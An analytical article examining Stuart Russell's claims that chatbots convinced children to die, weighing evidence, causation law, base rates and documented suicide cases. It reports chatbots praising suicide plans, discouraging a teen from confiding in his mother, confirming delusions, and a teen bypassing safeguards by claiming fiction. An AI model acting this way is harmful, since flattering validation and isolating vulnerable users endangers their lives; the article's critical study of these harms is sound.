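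Russell makes his strongest statement in *I Don't Want AI Systems To Convince My Children To Die*, a short video clip from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which also printed his words. "I do not want AI systems convincing my children to commit suicide," he says. He then adds, "And that has happened to some people's children." He calls it a tragedy and says that those responsible must pay compensation and that it must not happen again.

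NDTV gives no date for the clip, which was online by 17 April 2026. Russell probably recorded it in February, when he was in India for the country's AI summit. Kerala Kaumudi's *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer* (2026), dated 19 February, mentions that he spoke there on a private television channel's program. NDTV is a private channel, but the newspaper does not name the channel, so the February date is unconfirmed.

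"Convincing" is much stronger than anything in the 2023 testimony. It implies that the chatbot changed the child's mind, or at least led an undecided child to decide. A chatbot could supply information about methods, or keep a suicidal child company, without doing either. So the Munich transcripts, as the columnist describes them, would not prove what Russell says in the clip.

"Children" is also ambiguous. Most people who hear the clip will think of minors, but a parent could also use the word for a son of 23, and the difference affects which cases count. On either reading, Russell is claiming more than one death, because he speaks of "some people's children". He names no one in the clip, so anyone checking the statement has to work out which cases he may have meant.

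### Psychosis and the Musk trial in May 2026

Russell briefly mentioned psychosis to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*. Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, for example by holding delusions. In the story SecurityWeek reprinted, the reporter wrote that emotional attachments take some chatbot users "down a spiral of psychosis". That is the reporter's wording, and Russell's own may have been more or less careful.

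Russell gave this testimony under oath, with OpenAI's lawyers in the room. As reported, it is narrower than what he says in the NDTV clip. It concerns some users, not children in particular, and the reporter does not list suicide among the dangers. The trial was not about AI safety, so he had little reason to discuss individual deaths.

The press often calls this kind of case "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that grow or deepen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. The reporter's sentence suggests that attachment comes first and psychosis follows. But people who are already becoming unwell may also withdraw from friends and spend their nights talking to a chatbot. In some cases, the illness may drive the chatbot use and the chatbot may make the illness worse.

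### The ERR interview of November 2026

Daily Baltic published an English summary of Russell's remark to ERR about chatbots trained to please users. The summary does not quote him directly or mention suicide or psychosis. The harm he describes in it is a wrong answer. He does not say there that the same training could hurt someone in despair, though it plausibly could.

He also told ERR that children who hand demanding mental work to AI can quickly lose the ability to think independently. This kind of reliance differs from emotional reliance and has little bearing on the deaths.

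### Attacks on other people

Russell does not say in any of these remarks that a chatbot urged someone to attack another person. He comes closest when he talks about weapons. In his Senate testimony, he cited an MIT exercise in which chatbots gave students, within an hour, information relevant to starting a pandemic. His warning to ERR about open-weight models was also about biological weapons. In both cases he was worried that AI would help users do harm they already intended.

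Russell also wrote in the testimony that if hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, the programs might gradually make the public more hostile to China and a nuclear war more likely. This concern is about public opinion, not about one user harming one victim. Cases in which chatbot users attacked other people are relevant to judging how dangerous chatbots are, but they do not confirm or refute any of these statements.

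### The claims to check

Russell often combines several claims in a sentence or two. The table separates them, because some could be true and others false.

| Claim | Where the wording comes from | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Children have died by suicide after using chatbots | NDTV | Death records, court papers and families' accounts |
| A chatbot convinced them to do it | NDTV | The full conversations, and what else was happening in the children's lives |
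| A chatbot offered a suicidal child company in the act | The New World | The chat logs and the child's age |
| Chatbots claim to be conscious or in love, and some users become dependent on them | Nick R.J. | Chat logs, and studies that follow users over time |
| Attachment to a chatbot leads some users into psychosis | SecurityWeek | Medical histories that show which came first |
| Training to please users makes chatbots give harmful answers | Daily Baltic, on wrong answers only | Tests of the same model before and after training |
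| Those responsible should pay compensation | NDTV | Moral and legal argument as well as facts |

Russell's explanation of the harm is his hardest claim to pin down, because he has given more than one. In the Senate testimony and in Munich, he said that a model picks up dangerous habits from human text and that RLHF removes most but not all of them. He told ERR that training is a source of the trouble, because it teaches the model to please. Both can be true of the same chatbot, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is habits that RLHF failed to remove, more training of the same kind should help, but if raters are rewarding agreement, it could make the chatbot worse for a user who wants his despair confirmed.

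In his 2023 testimony he gave a third explanation, that models absorb human goals such as winning someone's love and then pursue them in conversation. In the *Diary of a CEO* interview he focused more on how people react to a machine that calls itself "I". In these remarks he did not say which explanation accounts for the deaths.

Russell's demand for compensation is a value judgment, though it depends partly on facts. In the clip he speaks only of "those responsible" and doesn't name a company. Someone could accept that a chatbot contributed to a death and still disagree about how much its maker owes, especially if the user had got around the safeguards. Makers of ordinary tools don't usually pay when people misuse them, and Russell has some sympathy with that argument. He told Radio Davos that nobody would hold a calculator's manufacturer liable for deaths because someone had used it to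 work out a lethal dose for a biological weapon. But he thought a chatbot was "a little different", because it produces language that can do harm directly.

In the same interview he argued that lawsuits after someone has been harmed are not enough. The police fine drivers for speeding even when no one is killed, and he wanted governments to fine companies in the same way when their systems gave unlicensed medical advice. A similar rule for advice on suicide would avoid the most difficult question in these cases, which is whether the chatbot helped to cause the death. A family seeking compensation usually has to show that it did, but a regulator could impose a fine based on the conversation alone.

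## How to judge whether a chatbot contributed to a death or an attack

Anyone checking a claim like Russell's should ask, in order, what exactly the chatbot is said to have done, how good the source is, what else was happening in the person's life, and what would probably have happened without the chatbot. People who start with the last question often argue about causes before they know what the chatbot wrote.

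### Choosing the verb

One conversation can contain encouragement, facilitation and failure to discourage, even if the chatbot also gives the number of a crisis line. The transcript is enough to establish any of the three, whatever the user does next. If a chatbot praised a man's decision to die, it encouraged suicide even if he is still alive.

Saying that a chatbot "convinced" someone requires evidence that they were undecided, that the chatbot pressed them, and that they then changed their mind. The evidence is stronger if they later repeated the chatbot's reasons to a friend or in a note. Saying that it "caused" a death requires the most evidence, because it implies that the person would otherwise have lived, and a chat log alone can't show that.

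The same verbs can describe a chatbot's part in attacks on other people. In those cases it also matters whether the company noticed a threat and told nobody, but that depends on the company's staff and rules, and it can happen even if every chatbot reply was harmless.

Careful readers can disagree even about the easier verbs. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, had pairs of clinicians read 185 accounts of harm that people had sent to a support group. The raters agreed perfectly on which accounts described a death by suicide. On whether a chatbot had encouraged harm, they agreed 83.8% of the time. That sounds high, but two raters who give the same answer to most accounts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

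$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for encouragement was 0.44, which implies that about 71% agreement would be expected by chance.

These raters had only brief accounts, and full conversations would probably help. But clinicians who rated actual model replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A statement that a chatbot "encouraged" someone is therefore stronger evidence when it quotes what the chatbot said.

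### Grading the source

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Press report | That someone made a claim, and sometimes what the documents say | The reporter may have seen only one side's material |
| Complaint | What the family alleges | Nobody has tested it yet |
| Quoted log | That the chatbot wrote certain words, if the quotation is genuine | Someone chose the lines |
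| Full log | What both sides wrote, and in what order | It leaves out the rest of the person's life |
| Company admission | That a safeguard failed | It is often too general to apply to one death |
| Inquest | How someone died, and often in what circumstances | It does not decide who is liable |
| Court finding | Facts decided after both sides have presented evidence | It covers only the questions the court had to answer |

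This ranking is approximate, because a full log shows what a chatbot wrote more reliably than a verdict does, but a verdict is better evidence of whether those words contributed to a death or an attack.

The most common error is probably treating the claims in a complaint as a court's findings. In a US court, a company usually responds to a complaint by asking the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. So when a judge lets a lawsuit go ahead, it doesn't mean that the judge believed the family. Complaints are still useful because they often quote conversations at length. The quotations are usually more reliable than the story around them, because a lawyer who invented one would risk serious punishment.

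Both sides can also mislead by quoting selected lines. In a log of 3,000 messages, a chatbot might recommend a crisis line 40 times and approve of the user's plan 12 times. The family's lawyers can quote only the approvals, and the company can truthfully say that the chatbot urged him to get help 40 times. A reader needs to know the order of the messages. The 40 recommendations are a weak defense if they came in the spring and the chatbot approved of the plan on the user's last night.

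A full log should include deleted chats, timestamps, the model version, and any hidden instructions or stored notes that the software gave the model. It should also show whether the user had asked for fiction. The company usually holds most of this, so outsiders often need a lawsuit to get it.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges cases in which the company's filters let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. This admission confirms that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show that they failed in a given conversation or that anyone died as a result.

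A settlement isn't an admission of fault unless the company agrees to make one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a CNN report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Companies settle because they expect to lose, but also to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents. US rules of evidence generally stop a party from using a settlement to prove that the other side was liable. A settlement mostly means that no court will decide the claims, so it doesn't show that they were weak either.

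Inquests are more informative about causes, though many countries do not hold them. In England a coroner cannot decide civil or criminal liability, but can find that something contributed more than minimally to a death. In 2022 a London coroner found this of social media content a 14-year-old girl had seen before she died. An inquest could treat a chatbot log in the same way.

### What else was happening

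Most suicides have several causes. Researchers study them partly through psychological autopsies, in which they interview relatives and read medical records, ideally comparing the person who died with similar people who did not. They commonly find mental illness, earlier suicide attempts, alcohol use, pain, or a recent loss or conflict, often in combination. Even so, known risk factors are poor predictors of who will die by suicide.

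Dates matter most, because heavy chatbot use can result from distress as well as cause it, as with psychosis. Medical records, school reports, messages to other people and search histories can help show which came first.

The accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed are weak evidence about people's earlier psychiatric history. An earlier diagnosis was reported in 54.7% of the first-hand accounts, but in only 8.9% of the accounts from relatives, partners and friends. The form for the second group didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains much of the low figure. All four suicides were in that group. Nobody verified the accounts, and Morrin and colleagues say the accounts cannot show what caused the harm or how common it is.

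A chatbot may have contributed to a suicide even if there were other causes, because removing one of several causes can be enough to prevent a death. When countries have made a common method of suicide harder to access, total suicides have often fallen, which could not happen if everyone switched to another method. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. The claim that someone would have died without the chatbot therefore needs evidence too.

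The conversation can supply some of the evidence. If a suicidal user writes that he wants to tell his brother how he feels and the chatbot talks him out of it, the chatbot has removed a chance of rescue. It is harder to know what he would have done without the chatbot. He might have talked to a friend, found a more harmful website, or talked to nobody.

### How courts treat causation

Courts usually start with the but-for test: would the death have happened but for what the defendant did? In a civil case the family has to show that the answer is probably no, meaning a probability above 50%. This can be very hard even when a product is dangerous. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people in a certain state of mind would die within a year, and that encouragement from a chatbot raises this to 30 and saves nobody. The relative risk, *RR*, is 30/20, or 1.5. If nothing else is known about one of the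 people who died, the probability that he would otherwise have survived the year is

$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR} = \frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 33\%$$

On these numbers alone, all 30 families would lose, although the chatbot had caused ten deaths. The probability that it caused a particular death passes 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. Real cases don't depend on statistics alone, since a log or a witness may show what changed one person's mind. Still, a product could cause many deaths without anyone being able to prove that it caused a particular one.

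The but-for test gives an odd result when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. Some courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Judges in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, tell juries that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. They usually also tell juries that conduct does not count if the same harm would have happened without it, which limits how much the test helps families.

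A company can also argue that suicide is an intervening act, meaning a free choice that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. Judges traditionally accepted this argument. The main exceptions are for defendants who left the person mentally unable to resist the impulse, and for those with a special duty to keep someone safe, such as hospitals and jails. Many courts now also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. A chatbot company would have some trouble claiming that it wasn't, because one stated purpose of its safeguards is to prevent suicide. In an attack, the intervening act is another person's crime. The company's argument is usually stronger there, but weaker if it knew about a specific threat.

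Courts accept that words can cause a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. The judge relied on the fact that she told him to resume the attempt after he had broken it off. Showing that a chatbot "convinced" someone requires the same kind of evidence, that the person hesitated, was told to go ahead, and then did so.

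### Deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

Some chatbot users will die by suicide whatever chatbots do. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. The global suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Rounding the rate to 9 gives

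$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 108{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

or about 2,080 a week. This is the base rate, meaning how often something happens in a population anyway, whatever the suspected cause. In February 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, the same sum gave 81,000 a year, or about 1,560 a week.

Both the user count and the suicide rate are rough. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that OpenAI may count someone with two accounts twice, and that it has used browser cookies to identify visitors who do not log in. Suicide rates also differ by region, from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). The estimate would be 36,000 suicides a year with 900 million distinct users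 and the lowest of these rates, and 138,000 with 1.2 billion and the highest. Users also differ from the general population in age, income and probably mental health. Still, many thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them.

A person's use of a chatbot before their death is very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. About one person in seven worldwide uses ChatGPT in a given week, so we should expect reporters to find such cases even if chatbots never contributed to a death. The chatbot's replies are much better evidence, because widespread use doesn't explain why a chatbot would praise a user's plan to die.

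The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year. That change would be too small to detect in the global totals, as would a 1% fall in risk. *Global, regional and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* puts the number of suicides in 2021 at 746,000, with an uncertainty interval from 692,000 to 800,000. Many countries also record suicides badly. According to the World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, only 86 of 183 countries had death records good enough for the WHO to estimate rates directly. It had to model rates for the rest, which account for about 61% of suicides.

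Suicide is much rarer before the mid-teens, so a given number of deaths among children who use a chatbot would be more surprising than the same number among older users. The same is true of rare crimes such as mass shootings. But researchers would need to know how many children or potential attackers use each service before they could estimate how surprising the number is.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

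In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. If the share has stayed the same, the number is now about 1.8 million, though OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly.

It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The 0.15% is a share of weekly users, but heise's *ChatGPT*, an article on a German technology site, gave it as a share of conversations. Most people use ChatGPT for many other things in the same week, so the share of conversations is probably much lower.

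The estimate shows that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT about suicide, but it doesn't measure how many of them died, how many felt better afterwards, or whether ChatGPT affected their state of mind. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly figure, because the same people may be counted in more than one week.

Some of the users OpenAI flags as possibly suicidal may not be. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are in danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of the alarms would be false. OpenAI has not published the error rates outsiders would need to do this calculation with real numbers. The detector also misses people who never say what they are planning.

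OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's replies. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the result does not mean that ChatGPT failed 9% of suicidal users. A reply can also fall short of the company's standard without encouraging suicide.

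### Why counts of incidents mislead

Reported incidents can rise because chatbots have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists and families have become more likely to report a link. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, from 140 million to roughly 850 million. That growth alone could have produced about six times as many reports, with no change in the risk to each user.

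Counting the same case several times can make such cases seem more common than they are. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compiles from news stories. They looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most repeated the same deaths and lawsuits or discussed the problem in general. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

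In a second database, matches rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harms behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's figure was for users in distress, but it was counted as a number of people harmed by chatbots.

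The corrected figures of one and three are much too low to be totals, because news databases miss deaths that no reporter heard about, and a family may never open the chat log. Adding cases from other collections can reintroduce duplicates. The four suicides that Morrin and colleagues describe may include people whose families also sued or spoke to the press, but outsiders cannot check because the support group removed the names to protect privacy.

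Mengesha and colleagues also combined OpenAI's figures with web traffic data to estimate how many conversations US users had in which they sought support over suicide or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025, with a bad response in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. By these estimates, the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%, even as the total rose.

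The direction may well be right, but the totals are probably far too high. To get them, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were bad until July 2025. They took that rate from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent ordinary use. They also counted encouragement and failure to discourage together, so nobody can tell from the 4 million how often a chatbot urged someone to die and how often it just missed a chance to help. Their uncertainty model gave a probability of only 58.6% that use had grown while the harm per conversation had fallen.

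## Suicides linked to chatbots

Published conversations show that chatbots have encouraged suicidal people to die and given them practical help in doing so, and at least one of those people was a child. No public record proves that a chatbot *convinced* a child to die, although one family alleged this in October 2026.

The table lists the best-documented deaths. In the pending cases, the family's account is still an untested allegation.

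| Person | Age | Chatbot | Approximate length of use | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man known as Pierre | 30s | Eliza, on Chai | 6 weeks | No known lawsuit |
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Character.AI | 3 months | Settlement agreed |
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI | 10 months | Settlement agreed |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | 7 months | Pending |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | ChatGPT | 21 months | Pending |
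| Sophie Rottenberg | 29 | ChatGPT | Several months | No known lawsuit |
| Christian Faith Madison | 29 | ChatGPT | 6 months | Pending |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | 3 months | Pending |

### Early cases on Chai and Character.AI

The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the first widely known case in March 2023. A married father who had become extremely anxious about climate change spent six weeks confiding in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. His widow showed journalists the chat logs. According to Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots*, Eliza asked why he had not died sooner if he wanted to, and appeared to offer to die with him.

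If the logs are genuine, the chatbot Eliza encouraged the man's suicide. His widow believed he would still be alive without it, but his anxiety began before he used it, and no court seems to have examined the case. Chai's founder acknowledged what had happened and said the company was working to make the model safer.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023 after about three months on Character.AI, mostly talking to a character called Hero. Her parents, who sued in September 2025, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that she had confided suicidal feelings to Hero 55 times and that it never directed her to real help. They said she had mild anxiety but had otherwise been doing well. In one published reply, Hero told her not to think of solutions like that and said the two of them would work through it together. On the published evidence, the chatbot objected to suicide rather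 than encouraging it, but offered its own support instead of getting her the adult help she needed.

The record for Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024, is more ambiguous. He had spent about ten months on Character.AI, much of it in a romantic role-play with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of his last exchange. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character answered, "please do, my sweet king." The paper classifies this as implicit escalation, because the chatbot did not explicitly tell him to harm himself.

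Anyone who knows that Setzer died by suicide will read "home" as death. A program continuing a love story could have produced the same line without representing that meaning, though this hardly excuses a product that let a suicidal 14-year-old play the scene. In an earlier exchange that the *New York Times* published in October 2024, the character told Setzer that it would not let him hurt himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged a much worse reply in her complaint. He once said he was unsure whether his suicide plan would work, she alleged, and the chatbot answered that this was no reason not to go through with it.

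Garcia told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the chatbot had never encouraged her son to seek help from his family or a professional, NPR reported. Setzer had seen a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but he reportedly preferred talking to the character. Character.AI said Setzer had rewritten some of the chatbot's most sexually explicit replies himself, so even a genuine log may contain words the model didn't write. The company told NPR that it had added a separate experience for under-18s, tools for parents and prominent disclaimers that its characters are not real people.

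### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents then found the conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes the conversations at length, which makes his the best-documented of the children's cases.

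The quotations show ChatGPT both facilitating and encouraging suicide. It gave him information about methods over several months and commented on his preparations on the last night. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and it offered to help him write them a letter. Its last quoted message told him that his wish to die was not irrational or cowardly.

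Two replies from 27 March may matter even more, because they steered him away from people who could have helped. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

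The complaint confirms that ChatGPT also urged him to get help, but mostly does not quote those replies. When he sent a series of messages saying he would die that night, Edelson PC writes only that ChatGPT answered each one with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then kept talking. Elsewhere the lawyers replace a reply with a bracketed note saying that ChatGPT initially resisted and gave crisis resources. When he wrote on 10 March that fear and a little hope were holding him back, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

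OpenAI put a number on this in its reply in court on 25 November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported, and that a full reading of the chats showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The family's lawyers have their own counts:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.
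- By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The 1,275 mentions are hard to interpret because a referral to the US crisis line may itself add one. The line, which anyone can call or text on 988, is named the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The number of flagged messages is more useful. Together, the two sides' figures give roughly one suggestion of help for every four flagged messages, though the sides may have counted differently. Neither side's totals show how many of the suggestions came in the final days.

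Adam's father, Matthew Raine, gave senators a harsher account in September 2025. He called ChatGPT a "suicide coach" and said it had encouraged his son's darkest thoughts and "pushed him forward". NPR also reported that he testified ChatGPT had not referred Adam to professional help or the crisis line. If he meant that it never did, his lawyers' complaint contradicts him. However, the quotations in his testimony match the complaint, so the dispute is mainly about what the lawyers left out and what effect the words had.

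OpenAI's main argument is that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. It said he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years, and that he was taking a medication that can worsen them. The first claim is hard to dispute, because the complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. That weakens the claim that ChatGPT was his only confidant, but it doesn't justify ChatGPT advising him against confiding in his mother.

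The company also says he got around its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). In one quoted exchange he did, by saying that he was asking about a fictional character. But ChatGPT had already told him that it could help if his questions were for a piece of writing, and he had told it many times that he was suicidal. A safeguard is weak if a distressed 16-year-old can defeat it with one sentence, using an excuse the product itself suggested. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*).

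The family's case also has weak points. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide in February 2025 and that Adam's messages about self-harm then rose tenfold. The timing fits, but he was also becoming more unwell, which could explain the increase on its own. The lawyers also give two dates for the reply about not owing his parents survival, five days before his death in their introduction and the day before it in their detailed account.

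On his last night, ChatGPT mentioned that he had set a date in August. He died almost four months before that date. ChatGPT did not tell him to act sooner in any published message, but it had helped him take alcohol from his parents a few hours before he died. The log therefore makes it plausible, and in my view likely, that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

 It does not show that he would otherwise have lived.

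OpenAI says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal, and added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them secret. If the court releases the full transcripts, they could settle much of the argument about context.

### Zane Shamblin and the suits of November 2025

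Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs claimed ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. Four of the suits concern deaths. The other three, by Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, concern delusions or other psychological harm.

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who had just finished a master's degree, died in July 2025. CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of his conversation with ChatGPT from the night he died. He repeatedly made clear that he was about to die, and ChatGPT mostly answered with affection and approval. "I'm with you, brother. All the way," it wrote. It gave him a crisis line number only after about four and a half hours, and in its final message it told him to rest easy and said he had done well.

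One exchange comes close to showing that ChatGPT "convinced" Shamblin to kill himself. He had considered putting off his death because he would miss his brother's graduation, and ChatGPT made light of that reason, replying that missing it was not a failure, just timing. But he had been withdrawing from his family for weeks, and they had asked police to check on him in June, so he was already in serious trouble. His parents were the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents them. Their suit is civil, and no prosecutor has charged anyone over his death.

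The public evidence on the other three deaths is thinner:

- Amaurie Lacey, 17, from Georgia, died in June 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical information after he offered an innocent reason for wanting it. That would be facilitation.
- Joshua Enneking, 26, from Florida, died in August 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT helped him prepare, and that he described his plan in detail after asking what would make the company alert the police. Nobody came.
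- Joe Ceccanti, 48, from Oregon, also died in August 2025. His wife, Kate Fox, alleges that he came to believe ChatGPT was conscious and became psychotic.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died in early 2025, aged 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026). Nobody seems to allege that the chatbot encouraged her suicide.

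Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Rottenberg had used a prompt that made ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that she planned to kill herself, it urged her to reach out to someone immediately. At other times it recommended professional care, exercise and breathing techniques. Reiley objects that ChatGPT did not alert anyone to her daughter's plan. A human therapist who heard the same plan might have had to act on it and might have called her family. Reiley also wrote that her daughter had asked ChatGPT to improve her farewell note.

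Rottenberg was physically unwell and already in treatment, and it is unclear whether she would have confided in a person if she had not had a chatbot. Her case doesn't support Russell's claim about convincing people. It suggests that a chatbot that gives mostly sensible advice can still do harm if someone confides in it instead of in a person who can intervene.

### The private suits of 2026

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* that by July 2026 people had filed more than two dozen lawsuits blaming long conversations with ChatGPT for psychological harm, deaths and other losses. One of them concerns Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman from Alabama, who began using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024 and died in June 2025. Her family alleges that it fed her religious delusions, told her she was prophetic and not delusional,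 and described her death as surrender instead of suicide.

If those quotations are accurate, ChatGPT confirmed a delusion and encouraged the act. Judging whether it started the delusion requires her medical history and the early part of the log. OpenAI did not reply to Harrison Dupré's request for comment.

In January, the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, alleged that ChatGPT had turned one of his favorite children's books into a lullaby about dying. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

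The case closest to Russell's claim occurred in October. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, according to his family's lawyers. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

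Mathias's father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of one of his paintings that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. Evidence like this would help show that the chatbot persuaded him, since he seems to have repeated an idea from their conversations.

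But a word count can't show who introduced the idea or whether ChatGPT argued for death. Many teenagers read gloomy philosophy, and depression can draw them to it. Parents and police can also miss depression in a boy who hides it. The full log should show whether ChatGPT raised these subjects first, so this allegation is easier to test than most claims about what changed someone's mind.

### The state suits

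Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in a state circuit court on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages, so the eight complaints are not eight independent investigations.

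The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say, for example, that ChatGPT promoted or assisted suicide and violence, failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

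These suits could succeed where a family's would fail, because a state that accuses a company of misleading consumers generally has to prove that the company's claims were deceptive, but not that its product caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore not establish that ChatGPT killed anyone. This approach resembles the fines for unsafe conduct that Russell proposed in 2023.

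### Rulings, settlements and a bankruptcy

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in Garcia's case against Character.AI. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that the judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed. If she had accepted it, the family might have lost regardless of what the chat log contained.

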